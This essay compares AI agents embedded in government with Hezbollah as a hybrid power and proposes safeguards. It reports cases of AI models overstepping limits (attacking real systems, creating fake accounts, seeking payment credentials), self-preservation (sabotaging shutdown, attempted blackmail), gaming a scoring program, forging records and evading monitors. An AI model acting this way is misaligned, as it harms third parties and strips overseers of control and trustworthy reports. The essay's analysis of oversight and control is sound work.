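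Anthropic was assessing its own products, and it had already corrected itself once. In July it said the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, but it later considered that claim too strong. It has since agreed to an independent investigation by the evaluator METR.

The finding about concealment also covers only those four incidents. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs. Deceiving a stranger is different from hiding evidence from the testers, but a ministry could hardly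 trust a system that did either.

An AI given a task can still develop something close to an independent aim. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, since a system that is off cannot finish its work. It cites an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Similarly, Hezbollah acquired weapons to fight Israel, then used them against other Lebanese in 2008 to protect its military network. An embedded AI would come close to having an independent aim if, for example, a tax-auditing agent arranged its work over many months so that the ministry could not replace it.

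### Who gives the orders?

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, intending to keep them isolated from one another. It had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

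The agents quickly developed a division of labor. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it. The agents adopted rules for sharing equipment, including a way to veto another agent's action. Some agents recruited others to gather information for what they called the "collective", and the recruits risked failing their own tasks to do it.

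OpenAI had unknowingly tested how durable such a structure is. On 6 July, after an outage and a security investigation, it replaced the system that an earlier group of agents had used to communicate, erasing their messages. By 8 July, new agents were communicating through the replacement. The agent that started the main message board did not know there had been an earlier one. The conditions that produced the first network were still in place after OpenAI removed it.

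This is the strongest evidence that AI agents can form a command structure their operator does not control. But the agents used it for a narrow purpose, which was to pass their test, mostly by fooling the program that scored it. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how that program worked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI found evidence that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behavior. A researcher also told Wijk and his colleagues that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in some cases.

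The organization was also fragile. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at once, probably because an outside process ended them. Activity then fell sharply. Hezbollah, by contrast, went on fighting after Israel killed Nasrallah and thousands of its members. To meet this condition, agents in a government would need a lasting way to communicate across ministries and an organization that could survive officials shutting some of them down.

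### Are many copies one actor?

A government may run thousands of copies of the same model. Whether these amount to one actor depends on what counts as a single AI. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses several candidates proposed by the philosopher David Chalmers, including the model itself, a copy running on particular hardware, and a "thread", a conversation that continues as one running copy hands it to another. Chalmers prefers the thread. On his view, a ministry's chatbot would be as many individuals as it had conversations, and most would be too short-lived to accumulate any power.

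Arbel and his colleagues count AIs by their goals instead, because they want to know whom the law should punish. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty cares only about herself, punishing Anna for what Betty did will not deter Betty. If each twin is satisfied when either succeeds, they will cover for each other, and the law has to treat them as one.

By this test, the agents that gave up their own chances for the collective acted like parts of a single agent. But recruiters sometimes had to pressure them heavily, and the agents also quarreled and had to deal with impersonators. That looks more like a movement with members, such as Hezbollah, than a single mind. For this comparison, the copies need only shared aims and a way of acting on them together, even if they are not one individual.

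Running the same model is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. About 5 percent of the activity in the July incident came from GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly all the rest came from a different OpenAI model. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) says that what a model protects depends on what it identifies with. If it identifies with an objective that many copies share, shutting down one copy leaves that objective in place.

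Copies of a model can also have a combined effect without communicating. If twenty ministries use the same biased model, all twenty will tend to get the same slanted advice. This influence would not require allies, whereas Hezbollah had to bargain with several other parties to assemble 11 ministers out of 30. But copies that only share a bias could not make deals, such as offering a Christian party more ministries in return for its support, as Hezbollah could.

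### Office and followers

Governments are giving AI a role in official decisions. The UAE's agents for procurement and tax auditing are the clearest example, although the government has not said which decisions they may make alone. To meet this condition fully, an AI's output would have to determine the outcome of important cases in practice, even if an official still signed the decisions.

A constituency is harder to acquire, though some users are attached to particular AI models. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people complained that it restored the model for paying customers within days. It withdrew the model again in February 2026 despite further protests.

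AI systems used in government are more likely to gain dependents than admirers, much as Al-Qard al-Hassan's borrowers depend on it to return their gold. A pensioner whose payments go through an AI agent has reason to oppose switching it off, and so does an official who can no longer do the work without it. Such people would become a constituency if they organized or if a political party took up their cause. Even then, the pensioners might care about their payments rather than the software, and accept any replacement that paid on time.

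### Threats, absence and money

Hezbollah could put pressure on the Lebanese state by fighting or by walking out of the government. The July attack shows that AI agents can do serious damage to a computer network. Arbel and his colleagues note that models have also attempted blackmail in laboratory simulations to avoid being shut down. No AI is known to have threatened a government.

The prospect of losing an AI could constrain a government even if the AI made no threat. Suppose again that a ministry's agent makes 20,000 decisions a day and its 50 staff can make 2,000. If the minister switches the agent off for 20 working days, 360,000 cases will pile up. The staff would need another 180 working days to clear them, even if no new cases arrived. A minister who sees those figures will probably keep the agent. Hezbollah's ministers had to resign, or signal that they might, to get this kind of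 leverage, but an AI could have it without wanting anything.

An AI's supplier is the closest equivalent to a patron, because it has money and computers that the host state does not control. The AI has neither. During the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. It failed and found a free email service instead. A model can therefore look for outside resources when a task seems to require them, but Mythos 5 came nowhere near supporting itself.

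Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, believes that more independent systems are already emerging. He describes AI agents on blockchains (shared digital ledgers) that can move money and computing power without a human operator. In his view, they form a rival source of power that neither democratic nor authoritarian states can hold to account. He seems to underestimate how much these agents still depend on machines that somebody owns, in buildings that need electricity. A state can seize the machines if it can find them, though that would be harder if the agents could keep moving between countries.

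Changes in the law could also give AI its own resources. Arbel and his colleagues propose "algorithmic corporations", companies owned by humans but run by AI systems. They could own property, sign contracts and be sued. They are meant to make AI accountable, because a court could take a company's money if its AI agents caused harm. But a ministry that bought services from one would be dealing with an AI that had legally protected funds outside the state. The human owners could presumably close the company if they were willing to give up the income.

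### Actor or instrument?

Some scholars would call an AI an actor even before it met these conditions. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that certain AI systems already act as centers of power, and they count these systems as a fourth "societal actor" beside people, the state and enterprises. Their claim is about what the systems do in society and does not require them to be conscious.

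Their test requires that others arrange their behavior around the system, treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and be unable to bypass it easily. One of their examples is a bank that freezes an account because its fraud-detection software flagged it. They compare AI with corporations. The law came to treat corporations as actors because people already had to negotiate with them and regulate them, not because anyone had discovered that corporations have minds. Markets fail the test because no unified system produces their results.

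The opposing view is that AI remains a tool of the people who run it. Arbel and his colleagues quote the American legal scholar Jack Balkin, who wrote in 2015 that the key question for the law is how to divide rights and duties "among human beings" when machines help or harm someone. The bank chose the fraud software, decided how sensitive it should be and can replace it. A customer who cannot get past the software is really being blocked by the bank, and calling the software an actor may help the bank avoid blame.

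Arbel and his colleagues think this view is becoming less useful. An agent asked to organize a poetry reading may choose the venue, guests and date without any person considering those choices, so it seems fair to say that the agent made the decisions. But a person decided to hold the reading, and a hybrid actor must have purposes of its own as well as make decisions.

The test in *The Digital Gorilla* is too broad for a comparison with Hezbollah. A traffic light nearly passes it, because drivers plan around the light, must respond to its signals and cannot override them. Yet the city controls the light, which has no goals of its own. The instrument view can lead people to mistake legal responsibility for control. Iraq's prime minister has been the PMF's legal commander since 2016, but the state's pay and laws did not give him actual control. A minister who is legally responsible for an AI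 that she can neither understand nor replace would similarly lack control of it, and the AI would be a center of power, though not a hybrid actor.

### How an AI differs from an armed movement

Hezbollah had fighters in the early 1980s, members of parliament in 1992 and ministers only in 2005. By the time it joined the cabinet, it could survive without being in it. An AI embedded in a government starts with an official role and has no force, followers or income to fall back on, so it would have no means to resist if the government removed it early.

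A ministry can also withdraw an AI's access in minutes, and it can restore an earlier version or buy a different system. Lebanon, by contrast, has spent more than a year trying to enforce its order to disarm Hezbollah. The ministry's advantage shrinks as its dependence on the AI grows, and may disappear without anyone deciding to give it up.

An AI is easier to investigate than Hezbollah in one respect. Anthropic could restart Mythos 5 in the middle of an incident, change one piece of evidence and see whether it behaved differently. No similar test can show whether Hezbollah's leaders would still have chosen war in 2026 if Khamenei had lived.

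Other differences favor the AI. Hezbollah's power was visible to anyone who counted ministers or saw gunmen in west Beirut, and its walkouts showed which decisions it opposed. An AI's influence could be spread across thousands of ordinary decisions. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 license applications a day from one region and approves 57 percent when it should approve 60 percent. It would wrongly refuse 30 applications a day, or 7,500 in a year of 250 working days, and each refusal might look normal on its own. An official could find the pattern by comparing regions, but only if she had a reason to look and knew the correct rate.

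An AI can also spread much faster than Hezbollah, which took decades to place people in ministries and security agencies. A government can install one model in all its offices within months, and an update can change every copy's behavior overnight.

### Safeguards from Lebanon and Iraq

Governments can prepare while removal is still cheap. The Lebanese and Iraqi cases suggest five precautions.

Governments should keep enough staff who can do the work without AI. When Lebanon ordered Hezbollah to disarm, it at least had an army to send south. To keep the skills of all 50 people current, the imaginary ministry would have to give them 2,000 of its 20,000 daily cases to decide by hand. It would pay salaries it could save by using software, and those applicants might wait longer. The precaution could still fail, because in an emergency 50 people could keep only the most urgent cases moving. A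 reserve is also an easy target for budget cuts, and its pay can collapse even if the staff remain, as happened in the Lebanese army.

Using more than one supplier would reduce the power of any single firm. Hezbollah depends on Iran partly because no other patron could replace Iran's money and weapons, and a ministry with only one possible supplier depends on it in the same way. Adding a second supplier means another contract, more testing and perhaps a weaker model. It also protects less against bad behavior than against a cutoff, because different companies' models can share the same faults. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper found similar results in other providers' models, though the problems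 were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

No AI system should have sole charge of a government function. The PMF Commission decided who was on its payroll and also paid them, so the finance ministry could check only the total. A government could have one system recommend payments, a person or a different system approve them, and a separate office send the money. This would take longer and make it easier for the people responsible for each step to blame the others for mistakes.

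The division also fails if the checker relies on the system it is checking. Anthropic tested one of its AI monitors on the record of the PyPI incident. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because it relied on the model's written reasoning, which described the targets as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. But removing the reasoning can also make a monitor less effective. In another incident, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model had not written about the harm it was causing.

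A government also needs a log of what each system did, kept where the system cannot change it. If Khatib's sources are right, port and airport staff kept Hezbollah's shipments out of the official records, which left investigators little to examine. Logs take up storage, may expose private information and are expensive to read. Wijk and his colleagues used about $400,000 worth of AI in six days to study the July incident. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. It made errors they did not notice for some time. At least 96 of the transcripts also contained false records agents had created while testing ways to disguise their actions. The investigators found only small and obvious examples, but could not rule out others.

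Finally, governments should rehearse replacing a system before they need to. Siniora's cabinet learned how little authority it had over Hezbollah's telephone network only after ordering action against it, and had to back down eight days later. In the example above, switching off the ministry's main agent for a week would leave 90,000 cases undecided, so testing one office at a time or using the second supplier's model would be more practical.

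A drill might go smoothly because everyone knew it was coming and the supplier was helping, neither of which would be true in a dispute. A system with a secret loyalty could also behave perfectly until the drill ended. The replacement might develop the same problem, as happened when OpenAI wiped its agents' messages in July and new agents were communicating with each other again two days later.
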